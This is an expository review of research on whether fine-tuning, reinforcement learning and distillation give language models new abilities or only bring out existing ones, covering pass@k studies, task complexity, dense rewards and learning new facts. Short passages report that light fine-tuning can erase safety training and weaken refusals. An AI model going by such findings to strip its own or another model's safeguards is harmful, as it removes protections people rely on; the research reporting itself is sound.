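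How far these results apply to large models depends on the claim. The experiments show that a fine-tuned model can keep an ability it no longer displays. They are weaker evidence on whether fine-tuning can create one, because the researchers chose tasks for which the model already had a relevant skill. Even so, with a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed the model's internal computation, and some models learned to count *b*.

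Researchers also differ on what counts as having an ability. Jain and colleagues count an ability as present if a linear probe can recover the right answer from the model's internal activity. By that test, a model can have an ability even if it never writes the right answer, however many attempts it gets.

Some evidence from larger models fits the wrapper account. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that further, harmless fine-tuning could erase the behaviour a model learned in alignment training while leaving its capabilities intact. A developer who adapts a safety-trained model for customer service might therefore weaken its refusals by accident.

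But supervised fine-tuning and RLHF change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the wrapper is not a separate part. The base model is not neutral either, since it reflects the norms and gaps of its training data. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea that fine-tuning is a thin, removable filter. This is compatible with Jain and colleagues' results, in which the wrapper was a pattern of small changes to existing weights. The changes may be larger or harder to find in a model thousands of times the size.

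### Style settles early, accuracy keeps rising

The original hypothesis implies that a small number of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. In support of this, *LIMA* reported that training a model with 7 billion weights on up to 16 times as many examples did not change how helpful ChatGPT rated its answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the same implication on tasks with right and wrong answers and got a different result.

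They fine-tuned several Llama and Mistral base models on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, and roughly followed a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, for instance from 30% to 48%. Such a law can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

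Raghavendra and colleagues then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew, up to 7,500 examples for mathematics. So the hypothesis was right about style, but anyone who judged the model only by its style would have stopped training much too early.

They also showed that a preference test can favor the less accurate model. They trained one version of the Llama-3-8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. Preference and accuracy did agree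 on the multi-step questions.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, and that models can gain reasoning ability in fine-tuning. The first conclusion seems sound, but the second needs more evidence, because higher accuracy could mean either that a model has learned new reasoning or that it more often produces correct reasoning it was already capable of. Researchers have tried to separate these two possibilities with pass@k studies of reinforcement learning.

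A base model's low score in mathematics can also be due more to the prompt than to the model. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, asked models to solve GSM8K problems step by step without showing them any examples. The base models consistently outperformed their fine-tuned versions, by up to 32.67% for Llama3-70B. The fine-tuned models matched or beat them only when the prompt included worked examples.

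*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on 1,000 samples until its reasoning matched that of OpenAI's o1-preview. The paper takes this as a sign that the reasoning ability was already in the weights, and argues that no amount of fine-tuning can bring out a capability that pretraining did not supply. The experiment supports the first claim but not the second, because success with one small training set can't show that a large one would never add a new capability.

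### What the last layer can change

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much of fine-tuning is superficial. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a final layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. The paper counts a change as superficial if adjusting this final layer alone can produce it. Such a change can affect which words come out, but not how the earlier layers combine information from the text.

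They took a base model, froze everything except the final layer, and trained that layer to match the token probabilities of the fine-tuned version as closely as possible. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Test | Base model | Base model with new final layer | Fully fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Harmful answers to dangerous requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
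| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |

The new final layer alone removed all measured harmful and toxic output. In mathematics, it produced only 58% of the improvement on average across the 7B and 13B models.

One problem shows where the rest might come from. A customer buys pastries costing $204, $160 and $330, for a total of $694. The base model ignored the quantities and added up the wrong prices. With the new final layer, it set out the three costs in order, as the fine-tuned model did. This better layout fixed most of the solution, but the model got one digit of the total wrong and answered $894. The fine-tuned model answered correctly.

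If a change to one layer can make a model refuse dangerous requests, a similarly small change might undo that refusal. Chen and colleagues note earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can compromise a model's safety training. They restored 88% of the lost effect by attaching their new final layer to a model compromised in this way.

However, depth in the network may not be a good measure of superficiality. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared what six base models and their fine-tuned versions represented internally with what they answered. One test asked whether statements, some containing "not", were true. Linear probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still did not use this information in their answers, and fine-tuning corrected this.

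On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, fine-tuning made the answers worse on average, although the relevant information was again present inside the models. In both cases, fine-tuning mostly changed how information reached the answer. The weights responsible were in the middle layers for the first task and in the early layers for the second, at least in the two models that Laubrock could trace stage by stage. Fine-tuning can therefore change processing far from the last layer while leaving most of what a model represents unchanged.

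These results also make it harder to distinguish bringing out an ability from creating one. A base model that represents whether a statement is true, but answers as if it did not, has part of what it needs to answer correctly. Whether it is already capable of the task depends on whether some prompt within the allowed budget would get it to use that representation.

### The shortest program that adapts a model

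Much of this disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis, which left "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces those terms with a quantity that researchers can estimate, the amount of information that must be added to a model to make it good at a task.

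They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would have to be very long, since it would need to handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic. But if the program can call on a pretrained model, it may need only a short prompt or a small set of training examples. With θ for the model's weights and δ for the target score, the complexity of task T given the model is:

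C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, this length is small even though the task would be very complex without the model. There is no agreed cut-off for "small", so Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest program, but researchers can set an upper limit on it by writing programs and measuring them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds. The first contains a compressed prompt, the second contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them, and the third contains a small set of additional weights. The measured length includes the script and its data but not standard software libraries.

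The experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. With a minimal prompt, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K math problems. A program of 545 bytes, enough for roughly 90 words of uncompressed English, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

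Pretraining supplied most of what these programs relied on. The best program the researchers tried got 67.6% on GSM8K starting from the pretrained Olmo3-7B, but none got more than 1.1% when the model started with random weights.

Reaching a model's best score could take far more information, though. The best program for the pretrained Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was about 600 kilobytes. For the pretrained SmolLM3, it was about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all the model's weights at 16 bits each, and the score was only 58.4%. The developers' fine-tuned version of SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe this as a collapse in complexity, in which pretraining makes good performance possible and fine-tuning makes it easy to reach. Part of the collapse may have occurred because the developers of both models included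 GSM8K training problems in their fine-tuning data.

This approach settles several of the earlier disputes. Researchers had supported the hypothesis with seemingly separate arguments, showing that a few examples, a few changed weights or a good prompt could adapt a model. Each of these is a way of writing a short program. Prompts work best for the shortest programs, training examples for mid-length ones, and additional weights for the longest.

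It also removes most of the conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues. They took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score, and showed that this is false. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information a particular score requires. Five hundred bytes can bring a model to 72% even if getting to 90% would take gigabytes, so both sets of results can be right.

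The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is partly about method. Changing only the final layer of Olmo3-7B gave programs that were neither short nor accurate on GSM8K. That method's failure doesn't show that mathematics needs a large amount of new information, because other methods did better with less.

Task complexity does not show whether the base model already had the ability, because it measures the length of a program but not how long the program runs. A few kilobytes of code could spend weeks generating thousands of arithmetic problems, having the model attempt each one, checking the answers and training the model on the correct ones. The change would be tiny by this measure, even if the trained model could solve problems that the base model had no practical chance of solving.

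## Can reinforcement learning solve problems the base model cannot?

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards clearly helps models succeed on the first attempt, but whether it lets them solve problems the base model cannot is less clear. In mathematics, base models usually solve as many problems as their trained versions when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each, and some solve more. The case for new abilities is stronger when an agent must gather information in steps, or when the reward gives credit for partial progress.

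### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The mathematics tests ranged from school word problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion weights. The researchers also tested programming problems and mathematics questions with pictures, but the starting models for those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

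The trained models did much better on the first attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained one 7-billion-weight base model with six different reinforcement learning algorithms, to see whether the choice mattered. These are the shares of problems solved on a set of olympiad-level problems and on MATH500, which is easier:

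| Model | Olympiad level, 1 attempt | Olympiad level, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Six trained versions (range) | 23.8–28.1% | 67.0–69.7% | 73.5–75.6% | 96.4–97.4% |
| One version (GRPO) trained three times as long | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The six trained versions roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts. Longer training raised the first-attempt score a little further, but on the olympiad problems it left the model 5 points behind the base model at 256 attempts.

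The trained models also solved almost no problems that their base models had missed. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small base model got wrong when the software always picked the most probable token, but got right after training. When the software sampled tokens at random instead, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and about 24% of its single attempts were correct.

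Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' lines of reasoning were all present in the base models. To test this, they measured the average probability the base model gave to the tokens in the trained model's solutions, and found that the base model was quite likely to write those solutions. But they tested only two problems, and an average over a long solution can hide a few unlikely tokens that determine the answer.

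They also looked for the cause of the narrowing. A trained model usually gives less varied answers, so they raised the randomness of its sampling until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still fell behind the base model. Adding a weak KL penalty, which in theory should help preserve rare correct answers, made the score at 128 attempts much worse. Sampling 32 answers per question during training, instead of 8, helped slightly.

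### How the curves cross

Training can make a model far more accurate on each attempt and still leave it able to solve fewer problems given many attempts. Suppose a test has ten problems, and the base model has a 5% chance of solving each one on any attempt. After training, the model has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
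| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

The trained model solves seven problems almost immediately but never solves more. The base model overtakes it at 24 attempts and eventually solves nearly all the problems.

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at one problem and worse at another. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two AIME problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After a long run of reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

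Yang also found that many published crossings are less certain than they look. The scores at 50 and at 100 attempts come from the same set of answers, so separate error bars at each point cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires strong evidence that the trained model is ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger number. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on answer length, only one passed, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves may still cross, but 1,000 problems were too few to be sure.

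Whether the two curves crossed depended on the limit on answer length. They did not cross at 8,000 tokens, where one base model ran out of space on 31% of its attempts and its trained version on 12%. Unfinished answers counted as wrong. At 16,000 tokens the curves appeared to cross, but the evidence was too weak to confirm it. At 32,000 tokens they clearly crossed.

Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the training data of one of the models, and used the longest limit. Two trained models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss in up to 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, Yang trained a 1.5-billion-weight base model with four variants of reinforcement learning. All four trained models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind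 at 4,096.

The losses came from a small number of problems. Training raised the success rate on the average hard problem, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the success rate fell to zero. The trained model finished its answers normally on these problems but kept reaching the same wrong result. It still failed on most of them when Yang provided as much as the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

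### Do many attempts reward guessing?

The main objection to these comparisons is that a model with hundreds of attempts can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average. It would solve about 6% of the problems within 64 attempts and about 64% within 1,024.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. When they marked only the answers, the base model caught up as usual when both models had many attempts. When they marked the reasoning too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems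 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was wider for the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

On two easier tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model also soon produced correct reasoning, so training made less difference. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that its training, which used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, did not carry over to physics.

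They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning behind it. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 80% use flawed reasoning and reach it 10% of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the average reward is 0.26. Attempts with sound reasoning average 0.64 above this and flawed ones average 0.16 below it, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This works only if the model already reasons soundly on some attempts. It also fails if a bad habit happens to produce right answers, and Wen and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind many right answers late in training.

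Yue and colleagues had expected the objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the school-level problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had sound reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 it solved, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, each model had solved six that the researchers could judge clearly, and they found sound reasoning for five of the base model's and four of the trained model's. The base models also caught up in programming, where a solution that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

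Both sets of findings can be true. A base model may find at least one sound solution to most of the problems it solves, while many of its other right answers are luck. In that case, ordinary scores at 1,000 attempts overstate what it can do, especially on hard problems with short numerical answers. The result from Wen and colleagues also has a weakness, because an AI model with 8 billion weights did most of the marking. They had it mark each solution several times and checked some of the marks by hand, but it may still be biased towards solutions written in the style of a reasoning model.

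### A few decisions in a long answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where in an answer training makes the difference. They ran a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. If both models had the same first choice for the next token, the base model wrote it; otherwise, the software used the trained model's choice.

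When the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens and the base model supplied the rest, the combination solved 18.4% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model alone and 19.3% for the trained model alone. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%, a good part of the improvement.

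These results fit the view that most of the ability is in the base model, since it wrote 96% of each answer. But the few borrowed tokens influenced everything the base model wrote after them, and the answers became almost twice as long. When the base model used its own first choice at the points of disagreement instead, it did not get the same benefit and scored only 14.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only makes a model's most likely answers more common. They used a sampling method that involves no reward and raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so that an answer three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. This raised the base model's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, far below the trained model's 84.4%, and brought no consistent improvement on AIME. The reward matters because it can raise the probability of a correct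 answer that was not among the model's most likely ones.

The mixture also avoided some of the narrowing. Given 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Better accuracy therefore doesn't require losing rare solutions, although running two models at once takes too much computation for ordinary use.

### Agents that search in steps

A model solving a mathematics problem starts with all the information it needs, but an agent has to find information, and what it finds affects what it can do next. Zhai and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning lets such an agent solve problems the base model cannot. They used PASS@(k,T), their version of pass@k that allows at most T rounds of searching in each attempt.

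The experiment used three sets of 100 test problems. The first contained mathematics problems, for which the agent had no search tool. The second contained comparison questions that needed two searches, both of which the agent could plan from the question alone. The third contained two-step questions, such as asking the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. Each search question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant.

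Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of the already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 200 search questions, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained another on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions. Each version then had 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five searches per attempt on the search questions. The number of problems solved out of 100 was:

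| Type of problem | Starting model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost through reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two-step search | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the two-step questions, the pattern was the opposite of the one in mathematics. With a single attempt, the agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 33.5%, slightly below the starting model's 36.3%. It moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64 attempts. This is surprising because the training rewards success on each single attempt.

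The evidence that the agent gained an ability is weak. If training had made no difference, each problem that only one version solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. Six such problems would split 5 to 1 or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Combining the two kinds of search question gives 10 gained and 2 lost, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, but that calculation is less convincing because it combines the groups after the results are known. With a variant of the training that rewarded finding new combinations of paragraphs, the agent gained four two-step questions and lost three, so the result may depend on details of the method.

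The comparison with supervised training provides stronger evidence. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine two-step questions that the supervised model missed, and missed only one that the supervised model solved. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time. The supervised model also varied its searches much less. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried an average of 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the reinforcement learning agent.

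Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of learning, since both models trained on the same questions. But the supervised model copied demonstrations the researchers constructed, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own attempts. A fairer test would also include a supervised model trained on its own successful attempts.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model new capabilities, but also that it worked by reweighting strategies the model already had. Both can be true only if "new" means newly reachable within 64 attempts. A question that the starting model solves once in several hundred attempts would then usually count as new. Another uncertainty is that the starting model's earlier fine-tuning may have removed some of the original base model's strategies.

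### Rewarding partial progress

Clay and colleagues compared a sparse reward, which pays only for full solutions, with a dense one, which also gives credit for getting closer.

In one task, the model had to produce a particular film quotation, and the dense reward depended on how many letters of its answer would have to change to match the quotation. The other task was a single AIME problem, to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions form two families, of 67 and 51 pairs. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117, and a model that doesn't subtract the overlap gets 118. For this problem, the dense reward gave credit for five steps, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the overlap, and a larger AI model checked which steps were present.

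The success rates before and after training were:

| Task and model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10% | 92% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10% | 49% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problem, after training to suppress the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

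Clay and colleagues conclude that the limits other researchers have found come from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. The dense reward greatly improved models that rarely succeeded, but models that started at a success rate of zero did not improve. The two largest improvements started from success rates of 3.9% and 0.5%. At 3.9%, a model has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts, so the problem was already within its reach by the standard that Yue and colleagues use.

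The model in the last row of the table apparently learned much of the solution without ever giving the right answer. Clay and colleagues had trained it to avoid the correct answer before reinforcement learning. Its average reward under the dense scheme still rose to about 0.6, which is the reward for completing all five steps or for answering 118.

A dense reward also contains information that a sparse one lacks. The researchers had to know how to solve the problem, including the easily missed overlap, to write this one. Such a reward would be much harder to write for an unsolved problem or a bug whose cause nobody knows. The researchers also tested the model on the problem it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned anything it could use on other problems.

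### Whole solutions and component skills

Qu argues that nobody can predict what reinforcement learning will do for a model without first finding out what the model can already do. Two measurements should help. The first is whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts. The second is whether it has each of the skills the solution requires. To measure the second, a researcher tests the model on each step in isolation and takes the lowest success rate.

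When a model has the necessary skills and sometimes produces complete solutions, Qu expects reinforcement learning to make it more reliable, with most of the improvement showing when the model gets only a few attempts at a problem. A model that has the skills but rarely combines them correctly may learn to do so, but only if some of its attempts during training succeed. If the model lacks a skill, reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to help, and the model needs other training first.

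Qu's experiment with operations on five-digit strings tested these predictions by giving the same small models different preparation. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results on problems that mixed the two operations were:

| Preparation | 1 attempt, before and after | 64 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
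| Both, plus 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| One, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17% | 3% → 38% |

The model that had seen both operations and 300 mixed examples could already solve most problems, and it improved mainly on the first attempt. The model that had seen 100 mixed examples improved greatly at both 1 and 64 attempts. It could now solve problems that it had previously failed 64 times in a row. On the sceptical view, this should rarely happen.

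The measure of component skills did not predict the results as well. The model in the last row had seen the second operation only inside mixed examples, and it scored zero on that operation alone. By this measure it lacked a necessary skill, yet reinforcement learning still improved it, because the model sometimes produced whole solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that measuring component skills adds anything to measuring whole solutions.

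Measuring whole solutions can also mislead if the researcher samples the wrong problems. Gemma-3-1B began learning from rare successes that were all on training problems, so sampling those problems would have given a better forecast than sampling the test problems.

### When each side is right

A developer can give a model repeated attempts at the same problems, before and after training, to decide whether more training is worth paying for. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gave a 14-billion-weight model 64 attempts at each of 30 mathematics problems. The model solved 20 problems before reinforcement learning and 19 after it, all from the original 20, while its success rate on single attempts rose by 2.1 percentage points. Verma concluded that training sharpens a model without expanding what it can do, and cancelled a longer run.

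A difference of one problem could easily be chance, so the result does not show that training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems are too few for a precise estimate and that the test covered only one training recipe. It did not cover prolonged training, which the cancelled run would have tried. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that the longer ProRL procedure kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but that the gains levelled off on others.

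The sceptical view applies best when a model answers in one go, the reward depends only on the final answer, and the base model already succeeds sometimes. Most of the mathematics experiments meet these conditions.

The case that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is stronger when the model can learn from rare successes and then apply what it learned to problems it had always failed. Partial credit makes those first successes easier to find, and changing how the model sees the task can too. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) trained two versions of a 4-billion-weight model on logic puzzles with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The first version worked from the full list of its earlier moves, while the second saw the current state of the puzzle after each move. The first solved 2.5% of Sokoban puzzles,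 in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and the second solved 76.1%. In Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the figures were 0.2% and 75.0%. However, the second version relied on another component to keep track of the puzzle.

For the checkout bug, a developer could first sample a few hundred patches from the model and run the tests. If a few pass, ordinary reinforcement learning on similar bugs has successful attempts to reward. If none pass, the developer could supply the first steps of a known fix and see whether the model can finish it, as Qu also proposes. If it can, it may need only rewards for reproducing the fault and finding its cause. If it can't carry out the individual steps, it probably needs demonstrations or missing information first.

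## When does further training add new knowledge or skill?

Reinforcement learning that only marks each attempt right or wrong gives a model very little outside information. Other kinds of later training provide much more, including a stronger model's solutions, new documents and practice in another field. Learning from a stronger model can widen the range of problems a small model solves. Models can also learn new facts after pretraining, though slowly. One model became good at hacking even after its developers had removed the most relevant training material.

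### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes the usual procedure for reasoning models. Developers give questions with known answers to a large model that has already gone through reinforcement learning, and collect its step-by-step solutions. They discard solutions that end in a wrong answer, and often have another model correct the grammar and tidy the layout. The student then learns to reproduce the remaining solutions through supervised fine-tuning.

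In another variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher corrects them. At each token of an answer, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. A 5,000-token answer therefore gives the student about 5,000 corrections, while a reward for the final answer gives it one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (An Yang, Anfeng Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how Alibaba used both forms of distillation to build its smaller Qwen3 models.

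*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compares a method of this kind with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Before either kind of training, the model averaged 10% on the 2024 AIME problems. After 150 updates, the distilled version scored above 41% and the version trained by reinforcement learning scored about 25%. The reinforcement learning version reached only 35% after 240 updates.

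The teacher had 8 billion weights and had already been trained on the task with reinforcement learning, so the student benefited from that training. In a second test, on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, a student with 0.6 billion weights came to outperform its 8-billion-weight teacher, so copying the teacher probably can't explain the whole gain.

These scores are averages over single attempts, so they could reflect reliability alone. To test for a change in capability, Yue and colleagues gave a distilled 7-billion-weight model many attempts at each problem. It stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts they allowed, whereas the base model usually caught up with versions trained by reinforcement learning.

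Alibaba's researchers made a similar comparison on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights:

| Training | AIME 2024, 1 attempt | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 64 attempts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 83.3% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 83.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 86.7% | 1,800 |

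The *Qwen3 Technical Report* concludes that distillation expanded the model's reasoning potential and reinforcement learning did not. The gains on the first attempt are large, but each exam has only 30 problems, so the difference at 64 attempts is one extra problem per exam. The starting model had also already learned from a teacher model's answers, so neither version shows what reinforcement learning could do alone. Distillation needed a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning did, but it requires a teacher model that has already been trained.

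Distillation does not always outperform reinforcement learning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that distillation with a small number of examples outperformed reinforcement learning on the same base model, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found reinforcement learning ahead on base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Developers can also combine the two methods. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) reports that distillation substantially raised a small model's pass@k in mathematics, and that reinforcement learning afterwards added about 7 points on average.

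### Better reasoning or new knowledge?

A teacher model's solution contains both a way of reasoning and specific knowledge, such as a theorem the student model has never used. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two by having a teacher solve only problems that a 1.5-billion-weight base model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts, then training the base model on the teacher's solutions. These solutions should demonstrate better reasoning without requiring new knowledge.

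The student's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up with many attempts. The student never solved seven of the 18 problems that the base model solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. Kim and colleagues compared the student with a version of the same base model that the company DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 answers from its own reasoning model. That version solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% within 256 attempts and did no better with 512.

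Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation improves capability only when it introduces new knowledge. But their student trained on at most 30,000 solutions, while DeepSeek's trained on far more, from a different teacher and probably on harder problems. Any of these differences could have widened the range of problems DeepSeek's student solved. A teacher may also solve a familiar problem by an unfamiliar method, so limiting the student to familiar problems did not necessarily keep out new knowledge.

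Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a model trained by reinforcement learning can produce useful training data for its base model. The same base model solved 62.6% of the MATH500 problems, and training it on its own correct answers to other problems raised this only to 63.4%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 74.8%. When the researchers trained the base model on correct answers from that version, it scored 74.2%.

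In theory, training on the base model's own correct answers has nearly the same target as reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. But reinforcement learning draws new answers from the model as it improves, and those answers proved far more useful to learn from. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the answers were absent from the base model's output. The experiment shows only that they were better training examples, because the base model might have written some of them in a much larger sample.

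### Learning new facts

Facts provide a clearer test than reasoning, because a model can't work out an obscure painter's birthplace through practice. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether a pretrained Google model ever answered them correctly across a range of prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts.

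The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it gave more false answers about facts it had known before, probably because such examples train a model to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the familiar examples and few of the unfamiliar ones.

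Researchers later found a more effective way to add facts. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Zitong Yang, Band and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model further on a small collection of books and articles, then asked it multiple-choice questions about them without showing it the texts. Training on the original texts did not improve its accuracy. They then had another model use the texts to write hundreds of millions of tokens about how the people, places and ideas in each text were related. Training on this larger collection raised accuracy from about 39% to 56%.

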